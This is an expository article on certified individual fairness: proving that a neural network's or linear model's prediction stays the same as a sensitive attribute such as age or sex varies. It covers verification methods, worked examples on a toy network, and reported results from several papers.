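# Certified individual fairness: proving that a prediction stays the same as a sensitive attribute varies

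## Individual fairness and what a certificate adds to a test

Certified individual fairness is a branch of machine-learning research that looks for proofs about how a trained model treats similar people. These models make or support decisions about people, such as whether a bank grants a loan or an employer invites an applicant to interview. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as age, sex or skin tone, on which such a decision should not depend. A certificate is a proof that the model's prediction stays constant, or changes by no more than a stated amount, over a defined set of people who count as similar. Some certificates are exact, and others hold with a stated probability. The set of similar people may be infinite, for instance with one person for every age in an interval. A test runs the model on a finite number of cases and shows how it behaves only on those cases.

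The field combines the theory of fair classification with formal verification, in which a program called a verifier tries to prove or refute a property of another program. Here the other program is usually a neural network, a function built from layers of simple arithmetic whose constants are set by training on data.

### Groups and individuals

Group fairness requires a statistic, such as the approval rate, to be equal or close across groups. Individual fairness requires that similar people get the same or nearly the same prediction. John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, describe this as the difference between the average case and the worst case. A single pair of similar people with different outcomes makes a model individually unfair, even if the group averages agree.

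*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) makes the classic argument against relying on group statistics alone. Statistical parity requires that the people who receive an outcome have the same demographics as the population. A firm under audit can satisfy parity by interviewing minority candidates at the required rate while taking little care to invite the strongest of them, and can then cite their poor results as grounds for hiring none. An advertiser can satisfy it by showing an advertisement equally often to two groups while picking, within one of them, only people who are unlikely to want the product.

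Individual fairness has the opposite gap. Suppose a measure of creditworthiness sorts the population into two clusters, and a minority falls almost entirely into the weaker one. A lender who treats everyone within a cluster alike may satisfy individual fairness while the minority as a whole sees much worse offers. Dwork and colleagues work out how large this gap can get. When distances between people lie between 0 and 1, the greatest difference in outcome rates that an individually fair rule can produce between two groups equals their earthmover distance: the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the members of one group to make them coincide with the other. A certificate of individual fairness is therefore no evidence of equal approval rates, unless the two groups already lie close together. (For a continuous attribute such as age, group statistics also need measures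 of their own.)

### The definition and the similarity set

In the definition of Dwork and colleagues, a classifier M assigns each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, M(x). A distance d(x, x′) expresses how different two people are for the task at hand, and a second distance D compares two distributions. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SENSEI*, write the requirement with an explicit constant L:

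D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of people x and x′.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. The original definition sets L = 1 and includes any scaling in d. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between two applicants' probabilities of approval. If the distance d between two applicants is 0.1 and L is 2, those probabilities may differ by at most 0.2.

What the inequality requires depends almost entirely on the distance d. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply d, wanted it to be public and open to revision, and considered obtaining it one of the hardest parts of their framework. People still disagree about who is similar to whom. One common choice is a weighted distance over the input features. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) sets the weights of the sensitive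 features to zero, so two people who differ only in those features are at distance zero. The right-hand side of the inequality is then also zero, so the two must get identical predictions.

The definition of individual fairness does not require accuracy. A rule that gives everyone the same outcome satisfies it under any distance, as both Dwork and colleagues and Yurochkin and Sun point out, so a certificate is useful only alongside a measure of the model's performance.

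Most deployed classifiers output a plain label, which cannot satisfy the Lipschitz condition for any value of L, because the output jumps from 0 to 1 between applicants who can be arbitrarily similar. Dwork's classifiers avoid this problem by randomising. The verification literature mostly keeps the plain label and changes the requirement. It defines a set S(x) of all inputs that count as similar to person x, and requires the classifier to give them all the same label. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives two versions of this set. In the strict version, the sensitive attributes can take any value and all other features stay fixed. In the relaxed version, each other feature j may also shift by up to a tolerance ε_j. For a 40-year-old loan applicant with an income of 30,000, the strict set contains the same application with any age, and a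 relaxed set might also allow any income between 29,000 and 31,000.

For models that output a score, John and colleagues use a form between these two, which requires any two people within the input tolerance to get scores no more than δ apart. When δ is zero, the predictions must be identical.

### From a list of values to a range

Social scientists were testing for individual fairness long before there were models to test. Yurochkin and Sun describe a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, randomly giving each an African-American-sounding or white-sounding name. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The same procedure takes much less effort with a model, because the tester only has to change one field, run the model again and compare the two predictions.

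If the field has two values, the procedure is already a proof, because two runs per person cover the whole strict similarity set. Several categorical attributes require more runs, but it is still possible to check every combination. For example, three racial categories and a yes-or-no medical condition make six combinations. In *FairProof*, Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) rely on this. They assume that every sensitive feature has a finite list of values and loop over all the combinations.

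A loop like this cannot cover a continuous range, since there is always another age between any two. If records hold age in whole years, 73 runs cover everyone from 18 to 90, and for age alone that may be the sensible approach. John and colleagues nevertheless let age take fractional values, because it has many ordered values and a fraction of a year still means something. They enumerate only attributes with a few values. A proof for all real-valued ages also covers whole-year ages, but the verifier occasionally finds a violation at an age such as 37.4, which no record could contain, and has to discard it. Skin tone has no natural steps to enumerate. Under the relaxed definition, the set of inputs to check is infinite even for two sexes if a continuous feature such as income may change at the same time.

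Sampling from an infinite set can find a violation but cannot rule one out. Ma and colleagues criticize earlier methods for repairing unfair networks for this reason. Those methods correct the model on sampled pairs, so unsampled members of the same similarity set may still get a different label.

### Robustness with the sensitive attribute as the perturbation

The tools for covering an infinite set came from work on neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to change the output a great deal. A network is robust at an input x, within radius ε, if every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε gets the same label as x. Replacing the ball of radius ε with the similarity set gives the same-label definition of individual fairness.

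Yadav and colleagues use this resemblance to compute a certificate. They fix the sensitive features at one combination of values and compute how far the remaining features can move before the predicted label differs from the applicant's. They repeat this for each combination and report the smallest distance as the certified radius. If the three values of an attribute gave radii of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, the certified radius would be 0.3. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019) also draws on the resemblance, adapting the algorithms of adversarial training to changes in sensitive attributes.

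The two problems still differ in the shape of the input set. In a robustness check, every input can typically change slightly, for example by one step of brightness in each pixel. In a fairness check, one or two inputs can change a lot, perhaps age from 18 to 90, while the others change little or not at all. Methods that approximate a network closely over a small ball may approximate it poorly over such a long set.

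They also tend to differ in scope. A local guarantee covers the similarity set of one person, and a global guarantee covers every possible person in the input space. Robustness research has mostly pursued local guarantees, which are also useful in fairness because a bank can give each customer a certificate for their own case. Dwork's definition is global. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, stress that it places the same requirement on all points, whereas the radius that a robustness method certifies varies from input to input. Benussi and colleagues explain that moving from local to global is hard because both members of the pair are now unknown, which leaves no fixed input around which to approximate the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the usual construction, which makes two copies of the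 network, forces their inputs to agree on the non-sensitive features or to stay close, and checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than the tolerance.

Zhang and Sun (2025) note in *Correct-By-Construction* that a global guarantee implies every local one, but a local guarantee does not imply a global one. A global guarantee over the relaxed set can be too strict to be useful. If all the other features are continuous and each may shift a little, a chain of small permitted steps joins any two people. The label cannot change on any step, so only a classifier that gives everyone the same answer passes. A useful global guarantee has to hold some features fixed or limit the change in a score instead of a label.

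### Sound and complete verifiers

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the standard definitions. A verifier is sound if the property really holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. An incomplete verifier has three possible verdicts, which Zhang and Sun call verified, falsified and undecided. They add that verification by a sound method is sufficient for fairness but not necessary. If an applicant has no certificate, there may be a real violation, or the verifier may have been too imprecise or run out of time.

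Complete methods typically translate the network into logical constraints or into mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is exact optimisation with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. Their running time can grow exponentially in the worst case, as John and colleagues observe. Soundness is also limited, because the proof concerns the network as a mathematical function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that discrepancies between a full-precision network and the same network as deployed can be exploited to mislead sound verifiers.

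### A network small enough to check by hand

Ma and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs and one output:

y = 1 − 0.1 · ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 · ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Let x₁ be the sensitive attribute, with values in [0, 8], and let x₂ be an ordinary feature, with values in [−1, 1]. A person is approved when the score y is at least 0. The person (4, 0) scores 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 and is approved.

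Interval bound propagation is among the simplest sound methods. It replaces each number in the calculation with an interval that is certain to contain it, and carries the intervals forward layer by layer. The lower end of a weighted sum is computed from the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight, and the upper end of the sum is computed from the opposite ends. The method can be applied to the relaxed similarity set, in which x₁ and x₂ both range over their full intervals.

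| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 6x₂ | 0 − 6 = −6 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| x₁ − 6x₂ | 0 − 6 = −6 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| each ReLU | 0 | 14 |
| y | 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |

The interval for y is [−1.8, 1], but the true range is [−0.6, 1]. The interval is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLU terms as independent, although they share their inputs. A score of −1.8 would need both terms to equal 14 at once, which happens only at x₁ = 14, far outside the permitted values. The true minimum occurs when x₁ is at least 6|x₂|. Both terms are then active, x₂ cancels, and y = 1 − 0.2x₁, which falls to −0.6 at x₁ = 8. If x₁ is smaller than 6|x₂|, only one term is active and y stays above −0.2.

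The property is false in this instance, so no sound verifier can certify it. One counterexample is the person (8, 1), who scores −0.6 and belongs to the same similarity set as (4, 0). The negative lower bound alone does not prove the property false, because a loose bound can be negative even when every actual score is positive.

Holding x₂ at 0 gives the strict set. The formula reduces to y = 1 − 0.2x₁, and the decision flips at x₁ = 5. Over the shorter range [0, 4], both ReLU terms lie in [0, 4] and y lies in [0.2, 1]. Every score is therefore positive, which certifies that the decision is the same for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

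Interval propagation can also leave the verdict undecided. Let x₁ range over [0, 3] and x₂ over all of [−1, 1]. The true minimum is 0.1, so everyone in the set is approved, but interval propagation returns a lower bound of −0.8. Cutting the range of x₂ into four equal pieces and bounding each separately raises the lower bound to 0.1 on all four, which is enough to certify the set. Branch and bound, a family of complete methods, uses the same idea and keeps dividing a problem until bounds that are quick to compute suffice on every part.

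A test can miss denials in the same network. If x₂ is again held at 0 and x₁ ranges over [0, 5.1], denials occur only in the last 0.1 of that range, about 2% of it. Twenty random trials miss all of them about two times in three, and a hundred trials miss them about one time in seven. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of −0.02, so the certificate fails.

### Why not delete the column?

Under the strict definition, removing age from the data ensures that a prediction does not depend on it. A model cannot respond to an attribute it never receives, so it assigns a single label to each strict similarity set, and verification is unnecessary.

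Deleting a sensitive attribute leaves in place everything that correlates with it. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls the strict notion too permissive for this reason, and gives the example of zip codes acting as a proxy for ethnicity. Dwork and colleagues list discrimination through such proxies among the evils they want to prevent. Redlining, the denial of financial services to neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of colour, requires no racial data. They also cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the preferences his male friends stated on Facebook, so removing his own entry would have hidden little.

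Deleting the group column can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) constructs a case in which the same feature value predicts opposite outcomes for a majority and a minority. Without the group column, the most accurate linear rule classifies the whole majority correctly and the whole minority wrongly.

A certificate over the strict similarity set is no better at catching proxies, because the zip code stays fixed throughout that set. A developer who is free to drop the sensitive column could get the same guarantee by deleting it. The certificate is more useful to an outsider examining a finished model that already uses the attribute. A certificate guarantees more than deletion does when the similarity set is wider and lets other features vary too. In the toy network, deleting the sensitive attribute amounts to fixing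 x₁ at one value for everybody. With x₁ fixed at 4.5, a person with x₂ = 0 scores 0.1 and a person with x₂ = 1 scores −0.05, so two people whom the relaxed definition counts as similar still get different decisions.

Measurements on real data show how much certification depends on the width of the set. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of a general-purpose verifier and tests it on two small networks trained on the Adult dataset of census records. The paper reports the certified share, which is the percentage of evaluated people for whom the verifier obtained a certificate, first when only the sensitive attribute varies and then when the other features also shift, up to a given radius.

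| Radius for the other features | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers (16 and 8 neurons) | 89% | 87% | 81% | 69% | 50% | 22% |
| One hidden layer (50 neurons) | 87% | 86% | 82% | 71% | 50% | 27% |

Deleting the sensitive attribute would raise the first column to 100% by construction but would not determine the values in the others. The drop to 22% and 27% is not due to the sensitive attribute alone, because a change in ordinary features can by itself move a borderline applicant across the threshold. The wider set also takes longer to check. For the network with 50 neurons, the average time per person rises from 0.72 to 98.70 seconds.

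The choice of distance can help with proxies. Benussi and colleagues use distances that are learnt from data and account for how other features correlate with the sensitive one, so people who differ along those correlated features can count as close. Dwork and colleagues remark that one can certify fairness in their sense even when the definition uses data that the classifier never sees, which is the case when a column has been deleted.

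Some inputs have no sensitive column to delete. A face photograph is a grid of pixel values, and no single value records skin tone, which affects a large part of the grid together with lighting and camera settings. In text, a name or pronoun can reveal sex, and so can the choice of words around it. To certify a model that takes such inputs, someone must first construct the range over which the attribute varies. Yurochkin and Sun describe one approach for language, which represents words or sentences as lists of numbers and uses a distance that ignores variation in certain sensitive directions.

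## Bounding how far an income or credit score can move

In a table of loan applicants, age already has its own column, and for the simplest models, certifying that a decision stays the same as age varies takes one division. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose age has a weight of 0.02 per year and an applicant scores 0.5 above the approval threshold. Changing the age by Δ years moves the score by 0.02 · Δ, so the age must change by at least 0.5 / 0.02 = 25 years for the score to reach the threshold. The decision is therefore the same for all of the infinitely many ages within a smaller change.

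Using the sign of the weight can extend the certificate to more ages. Here the score rises with age, so only a lower age can make the applicant lose the loan. A 40-year-old with this margin would still score 0.06 above the threshold at 18, and so would keep the loan at every adult age. A 60-year-old with the same margin would lose the loan at ages below 35.

If other features may also shift, each by up to a tolerance ε_j, then in the worst case they all shift in the harmful direction. The score then changes by at most Σ |w_j| · ε_j, where w_j is the weight of feature j. This sum doesn't depend on any applicant's data, so the same bound holds for everyone, and a global guarantee on the score takes no more computation than a local one. A global guarantee on the label is much harder to get, because if age has any weight, a small change in age will move an applicant who is close enough to the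 threshold across it.

### Linear and kernel models

John and colleagues turned this calculation into a general method. They search for the two people whose scores differ most, among pairs who differ on each attribute by no more than a set tolerance. The tolerance is infinite for sensitive attributes. The model passes if that pair's scores differ by no more than δ.

For a linear score, the search is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which a solver can solve exactly, so the verifier is sound and complete. A linear classifier outputs only a label, so the paper multiplies the two people's scores, measured from the threshold, and searches for a negative product, which means that the two fall on opposite sides. It also claims that this problem takes only polynomial time (a fixed power of its size) if every attribute may take fractional values. The argument relies on the quadratic part of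 the product never being negative, which cannot be right for two numbers that may have opposite signs. The conclusion still holds, because an ordinary linear program can answer the same question by minimising one person's score while keeping the other's at or above the threshold.

A kernel model scores a new person by comparing them with stored training examples. With a polynomial kernel, the score is a polynomial in the person's features, which John and colleagues bound using sums of squares. For example, x² − 4x + 7 equals (x − 2)² + 3, which is never below 3 because a square is never negative. For larger polynomials, a solver searches for a similar form up to a chosen degree. Any bound it finds is valid but may be too loose, and there is no known limit on the degree needed for a tight one, so this verifier is sound but incomplete. The radial basis function kernel compares people using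 a bell-shaped function of the distance between them. The verifier for this kernel solves one small convex problem for each pair of stored examples with opposite labels. It runs in polynomial time but disregards scores within about 10⁻⁸ of the threshold.

They tested the verifiers on four datasets about credit, income and fraud, varying only the sensitive attributes. On every dataset, the verifier found a violation in an ordinary linear model and proved there was none in a linear model whose training data had the sensitive column set to zero. Each of these checks took under four minutes. In one violation, the model predicts an income of at least $50,000 for a married white professional of 60 who works eight hours a week, but a lower income if his race is changed to "Other". Polynomial models for German Credit, which has 20 features, took well over an hour each to check, and on two datasets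 the verifier reached no verdict for polynomial models.

Two of the four radial basis models trained with the sensitive attribute's column set to zero still changed a decision when the attribute changed. The column remains an input, and the kernel measures distance over all inputs, so a value that never occurred in training can still move the score.

John and colleagues also ran a random tester on the six German Credit models, with 50,000 samples. It found no violations, although the verifier had found violations in two of the models. On one of those two, the tester ran for four minutes and the verifier for 9.5 seconds.

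### Two copies of a neural network

A neural network has no single weight per year of age. The effect of a year depends on which neurons are active, and so on everything else about the person. Benussi and colleagues took over the definition with two tolerances and, in 2022, presented what they believed was the first method for certifying it globally for neural networks. Given a distance d between people and a limit ε, they look for

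δ_max = the largest |f(x′) − f(x″)| over all pairs with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε,

where f is the network's output, a probability in the case of a classifier. Neither person needs to appear in the data. A bound on δ_max also gives certificates for labels. If it is 0.05 and the approval threshold is 0.5, everyone who scores above 0.55 or below 0.45 gets the same decision as all similar people. Those in between have no guarantee.

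One of their distances is a weighted sum over the features:

d(x′, x″) = (Σ θ_i · |x′_i − x″_i|^p)^(1/p)

The experiments set p to infinity, so the distance between two people is their largest weighted difference in any single feature. The weight θ_i is zero for sensitive features, so similar people can differ by any amount in those features and by up to ε in each of the others.

The Mahalanobis distance, √((x′ − x″)ᵀ S (x′ − x″)), uses a matrix S to account for correlated features. S is learned by fitting a simple model that predicts the sensitive attribute from the other features, then assigning zero distance to differences along the directions that model uses. Suppose the model predicts sex from 0.6 times one feature plus 0.8 times another. Two people who differ by (0.6, 0.8) in these features are then at distance 0, and two who differ by (0.8, −0.6) are at distance 1.

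The constraints in a MILP must be linear, but the Mahalanobis distance contains squares. Benussi and colleagues therefore enclose the ellipsoid of similar people in a box. The box also includes people who are not similar, so the bound is still sound but can be larger than necessary. If the distance weights movement equally in 36 directions, the corners of the box are six times the permitted distance from its center.

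The program uses the two-copy construction, with one copy of the network for x′ and one for x″, and the solver maximises the gap between their outputs. Tying the two inputs together lowers the maximum gap in the toy network from the previous section, y = 1 − 0.1 · ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 · ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), with the sensitive x₁ in [0, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Interval bounds alone would allow a gap of 1.8. The scores run from 0.1 to 1, so any two people differ by at most 0.9, and two people with the same x₂ differ by at most 0.6.

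### Encoding the neurons

Apart from its activation functions, such a network is linear. A ReLU with input z and output y consists of two straight lines, and a binary variable η can record which one applies. In the toy network z lies between −6 and 9. The standard encoding, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* sets it out, then reads:

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z + 6 · (1 − η), y ≤ 9 · η

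When η = 1, the first and third conditions force y = z. When η = 0, the second and fourth force y = 0, and the first then forces z to be at most 0. The encoding is exact. Two copies of the toy network have four ReLUs, so they have sixteen on-off combinations, and the problem is linear within each one. Two copies of a network with 64 ReLUs have 2¹²⁸ combinations, so a solver can finish only by ruling out most of them many at a time.

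Benussi and colleagues use a more general encoding that also handles curved activation functions. They divide the range of z into pieces on which the function bends only one way, enclose the function between a chord and a tangent on each piece, and use binary variables to select the piece. The encoding is still exact for ReLU. For the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns a network's final sum into a probability, 32 grid points reduce the error to around 0.00001.

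A robustness check can leave out the final sigmoid, because the sigmoid never changes which side of the threshold an input falls on. A bound on the change in probability has to include it, because the effect of a given change in the sum entering the sigmoid depends on where the sum starts. Raising the sum by 1 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the sum starts at 0, but only from 0.98 to 0.99 if it starts at 4.

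The solver uses branch and bound, which gives an upper and a lower bound on the largest gap at each step. The upper bound is a valid certificate whenever the user stops the run, and more time can only tighten it. The worst pair found so far is a candidate violation. Because the encoding is slightly looser than the true problem, the user still has to run that pair through the real network and measure the distance between the two inputs.

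### What the bounds came to

Benussi and colleagues ran their experiments on four datasets. Three contain records of people: Adult (45,222 records, used to predict income), Credit (30,000, payment default) and German (1,000, credit risk). The fourth, Crime, has 1,993 rows, each for a community. They trained networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons, leaving out the sensitive columns, and set a time limit of three minutes for computing each bound.

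At ε = 0.25, the bound exceeded 0.5 for every network, so the method could not exclude a pair of similar people whose probabilities differ by more than 0.5. Such a pair would get opposite decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Benussi and colleagues conclude that this would happen, but an upper bound does not show that such a pair exists. Deleting the sensitive columns did not produce a useful certificate at that distance. Deeper networks tended to have smaller bounds, the reverse of what robustness researchers had observed. On Crime, Benussi and colleagues also bounded networks with two layers of up to 2,048 neurons, and the bounds grew with size, probably because the solver ran out of time.

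They then ran this search during training. For each training example, the solver finds the similar person whose output differs most, and in the second half of training the loss gives that difference the same weight as the prediction error. They compared the result with column deletion and with Sensitive Subspace Robustness (SenSR), which trains on unfair examples found by gradient search. For networks with more than one hidden layer, the certified bound was on average 78,598 times smaller than with column deletion and 27,739 times smaller than with SenSR. A few networks with bounds close to zero can dominate such averages. On a network with 100 neurons for the Adult dataset, the bound was 0.00072, compared with 0.042 for SenSR, a factor of 58.

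Training with the MILP was much slower. An 8-neuron network for Adult took 121 minutes, compared with 17 seconds using SenSR, and the 100-neuron network took nine hours. The gain was less reliable on Credit, where the bound had a standard deviation of 0.12 over five random seeds, compared with 0.0022 on German.

The bound can shrink without reducing how many decisions can flip. It is measured in probability, so training can lower it by squeezing all outputs towards the threshold. A model that scores everyone between 0.49 and 0.51 has a δ_max of at most 0.02, yet it can make the same decisions as a model that uses the whole range. A small bound forces even dissimilar people's scores close together. If features vary continuously, fifty steps of ε = 0.2 connect two people at distance 10, so with a bound of 0.00072 per step their scores differ by at most 0.036. Zhang and Sun, who later used this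 method as a baseline, also note that it limits the change in outcome without directly answering whether the decision stays the same.

### From every possible person to the average one

A global guarantee also covers people who will never apply. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratia and Weller, 2023) gives the example of a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small-business loan. To run faster, its method drops the global guarantee of the MILP paper, which Wicker also co-wrote.

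The method first computes a local bound, which limits how far one person's score can move. It encloses that person's similarity set in a box with sides parallel to the feature axes and passes the box through the network by interval propagation. The width of the output interval is the bound. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions.

The printed formulas leave some doubt about what this box contains. They define the distance using the inverse of S, but the appendix sets S to a matrix that maps the sensitive directions to zero. Such a matrix has no inverse, and the formula for the box would give a purely sensitive feature zero width. A reader would need the code to tell how far the sensitive directions varied.

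Wicker and colleagues extend the guarantee beyond the people in the data by considering every population within an earthmover distance γ of the observed one. In the simplest version, this means moving people by no more than γ on average. The certificate takes the largest change in score between each person and those similar to them, and bounds the average of these changes in every such population. To compute the bound, an optimiser searches for how much to enlarge each person's box, within the total that γ allows, to get the highest average.

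The main experiments used US census data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, ε = 0.05, γ = 0.1 and 1,000 people from the test set. The networks had two layers of 256 neurons. The table gives accuracy and the certified average change in probability for three prediction tasks.

| Training | Income: accuracy | Income: bound | Employment: accuracy | Employment: bound | Health insurance: accuracy | Health insurance: bound |
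|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive column deleted | 82.0% | 1.000 | 80.9% | 0.999 | 72.1% | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 78.2% | 0.995 | 74.3% | 0.639 | 70.9% | 0.899 |
| Penalty on the local bound | 77.1% | 0.130 | 74.3% | 0.178 | 69.9% | 0.288 |
| Penalty on the distributional bound | 72.5% | 0.042 | 72.4% | 0.067 | 68.1% | 0.071 |

A bound of 1 is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1. Useful bounds appeared only when the training loss included the bound, and achieving the smallest ones reduced accuracy by 4 to 9.5 percentage points.

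In return, the local penalty allows far larger networks. Wicker and colleagues used it to train networks of more than 4,000 neurons in under five minutes on a laptop, whereas MILP training had needed up to ten hours for 64 neurons. They describe the earlier global methods as limited to a few dozen neurons, which fits the training, but Benussi and colleagues had computed loose bounds for networks with thousands. Interval bounds also loosen as networks grow, and the gap between upper and lower bounds grew to almost a factor of ten as γ rose from 0.01 to 0.2.

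An average guarantee does not protect each individual. An average of 0.067 is compatible with the probability moving by up to 0.5 for 13% of people and staying fixed for everyone else. A bank could give an applicant the local bound as a certificate for their own case, but the distributional bound would establish nothing definite about that applicant.

The average also has sampling error. By the paper's formula, a sample of 1,000 people determines it only to within about 0.043 at 95% confidence, which is as large as the smallest bound in the table. The theorem also assumes that the optimiser finds the true maximum. Wicker and colleagues compared the optimiser with a slow numerical search in fifteen cases, and in six of them it found a lower value than the search did, once by 0.033.

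### What has improved since

Verifiers have advanced a good deal since 2023. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, pure MILP formulations scale only to a few thousand ReLUs, and the leading tools now combine fast bound propagation with branch and bound, often on GPUs. Extensions handle activations other than ReLU, and one scales to networks with tens of thousands of neurons. However, much of this progress concerns robustness around a fixed input, whereas a global fairness check has two free inputs.

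Researchers have also changed the requirement for such pairs. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) introduced the first automated method for verifying a version of global fairness that depends on the network's confidence. If the confidence in the decision about x exceeds a level κ, every similar x′ must get the same decision. The requirement doesn't apply to people near the threshold, so a classifier can satisfy it over a relaxed similarity set without giving everyone the same answer. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses a similar condition for networks built from logic gates with binary inputs. A solver for logical formulas can check these networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies branch and bound to relational properties, which include comparisons between two runs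 of the same network.

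## Checking every possible applicant: verification over a whole input space

A bound on how far a score can move doesn't show whether the decision changes for applicants near the threshold. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) checks whether the input space contains two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute and get different labels. The input space is a box in which each attribute has a lowest and a highest value taken from the training data (1 to 100 working hours a week, for example). Every combination of values within these limits counts as a possible person.

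A verifier may prove that no such pair exists, refute fairness by finding one, or leave the question undecided. Anyone can check a pair it finds by running the network on both inputs. A proof has to cover every combination, and the German credit data allows more than 435 trillion.

### Two earlier designs

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) works backwards from the decision. Suppose a network refuses credit to people over 60 who ask for more than 10,000 and approves everyone else. The method finds the region of inputs that leads to each decision, then drops age and keeps only the credit amounts. The refusal region then covers all amounts above 10,000, and the approval region covers every amount. They overlap at exactly the amounts where age alone can change the decision, those above 10,000.

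Finding these regions exactly is slow, because each ReLU can be on or off. Their tool, Libra, therefore first cuts the input space into smaller boxes in which few neurons have an unknown state. It never cuts along age, the sensitive attribute, so a proof for a box covers all real-valued ages. For every box it completes, Libra either proves fairness or reports where the decision depends on age. It gives no verdict on boxes that still have too many neurons in an unknown state at the smallest permitted size. On networks for the Adult census data, the best runs covered 100% of the input space with 10 hidden neurons but only 37% with 40, after eleven and a half hours.

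Urban and colleagues also trained networks on credit data from which they had removed any effect of age by adding a copy of each person, with the same outcome, to every other age group. The networks' decisions still depended on age. For loans above 1,000, the median network's decision changed with age in about 7% of the input space.

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) takes the usual two copies of the network and adds an output that is 1 when their labels differ and 0 otherwise. The result is an ordinary network with twice as many inputs, so a standard verifier can check that the new output is always 0. CertiFair's verifier is sound and complete. The two inputs may differ in each feature by up to that feature's tolerance, and a sensitive feature may range over its whole interval.

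The input space is divided by the values of the categorical features, and the result is the percentage of parts that contain no violating pair. When only the sensitive attribute could vary, an ordinary network for the Adult data passed in 1.77% of the parts. Adding a fairness penalty to the training loss raised this to 97.86% and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.3%. The penalty is a bound on the gap between the scores of any two people, similar or not, so it would reach zero only for a network that gives everyone the same score.

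CertiFair also offers a relaxed check that lets numerical features shift slightly. If those features are continuous, the chain of small steps described earlier means that a part passes only if everyone in it gets the same label, whatever the tolerance. The published shares for Adult still vary between 6% and 66% as the tolerance changes, so they presumably come from separately trained networks. At a tolerance of 0.03, checks around the training data gave a certified share of 100%, but only 66% of the parts passed the global check.

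### Cutting the problem up for a solver

Fairify uses Z3, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. The conditions again describe two copies of the network, and require them to give opposite labels to two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute. Any solution is a pair that violates fairness, and proving that no solution exists proves the network fair.

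In this form the problem is nearly always too hard. Biswas and Rajan gave the solver Z3 up to 30 hours for each of 25 networks, and it reached an answer for only one. Fairify makes the problem smaller in two ways before calling the solver.

Fairify first cuts the range of every wide-ranging attribute into pieces and combines the pieces into boxes. This gives 510 boxes for a bank marketing dataset, 201 for German credit and 16,000 for Adult. Cutting alone did not help Z3, but many neurons never switch on for inputs within a small box. To find them, Fairify computes an interval for each neuron's input and deletes the neuron if the whole interval is at or below zero.

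Restricting the inputs to a small box can remove all the branches from the toy network in the earlier sections, y = 1 − 0.1 · ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 · ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂). When x₁ is in [0, 3] and x₂ is in [0.5, 1], x₁ − 6x₂ lies in [−6, 0], so the second ReLU always outputs 0. The sum x₁ + 6x₂ lies in [3, 9], so the first ReLU always outputs its input unchanged. Within this box, the network is therefore y = 1 − 0.1 · (x₁ + 6x₂), which has no branches to search.

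This pruning is exact, since the smaller network gives everyone in the box the same output as the original. It removed 76% to 96% of the neurons in the bank networks on average, but 11% to 82% in the census networks. Fairify then uses Z3 to check each remaining neuron separately. If both steps use the same bounds on the previous layer, as in the printed algorithm, the second step cannot identify any more neurons to remove, because interval arithmetic is already exact for a single weighted sum.

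Z3 then has 100 seconds to check each box. If it reaches no verdict, Fairify uses a heuristic to prune further, running 1,000 random inputs through the network and deleting neurons that stayed off every time and whose values were small. Any later proof holds only for the pruned network, which may give some people different predictions from the original. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned network instead, which would mean keeping a separate version for each box. The heuristic pruning produced a verdict in about a fifth of the cases where Fairify tried it.

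### Twenty-five networks and no proof

Biswas and Rajan took most of their 25 networks from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and models, and the rest from earlier research. With half an hour per network, Fairify refuted 19 and left six undecided. Zhang and Sun report these figures, which cover only the first run. Biswas and Rajan then gave the six undecided networks an hour each, with smaller boxes and more time per box, and refuted three more. The final count is 22 refuted, three undecided and none proved fair.

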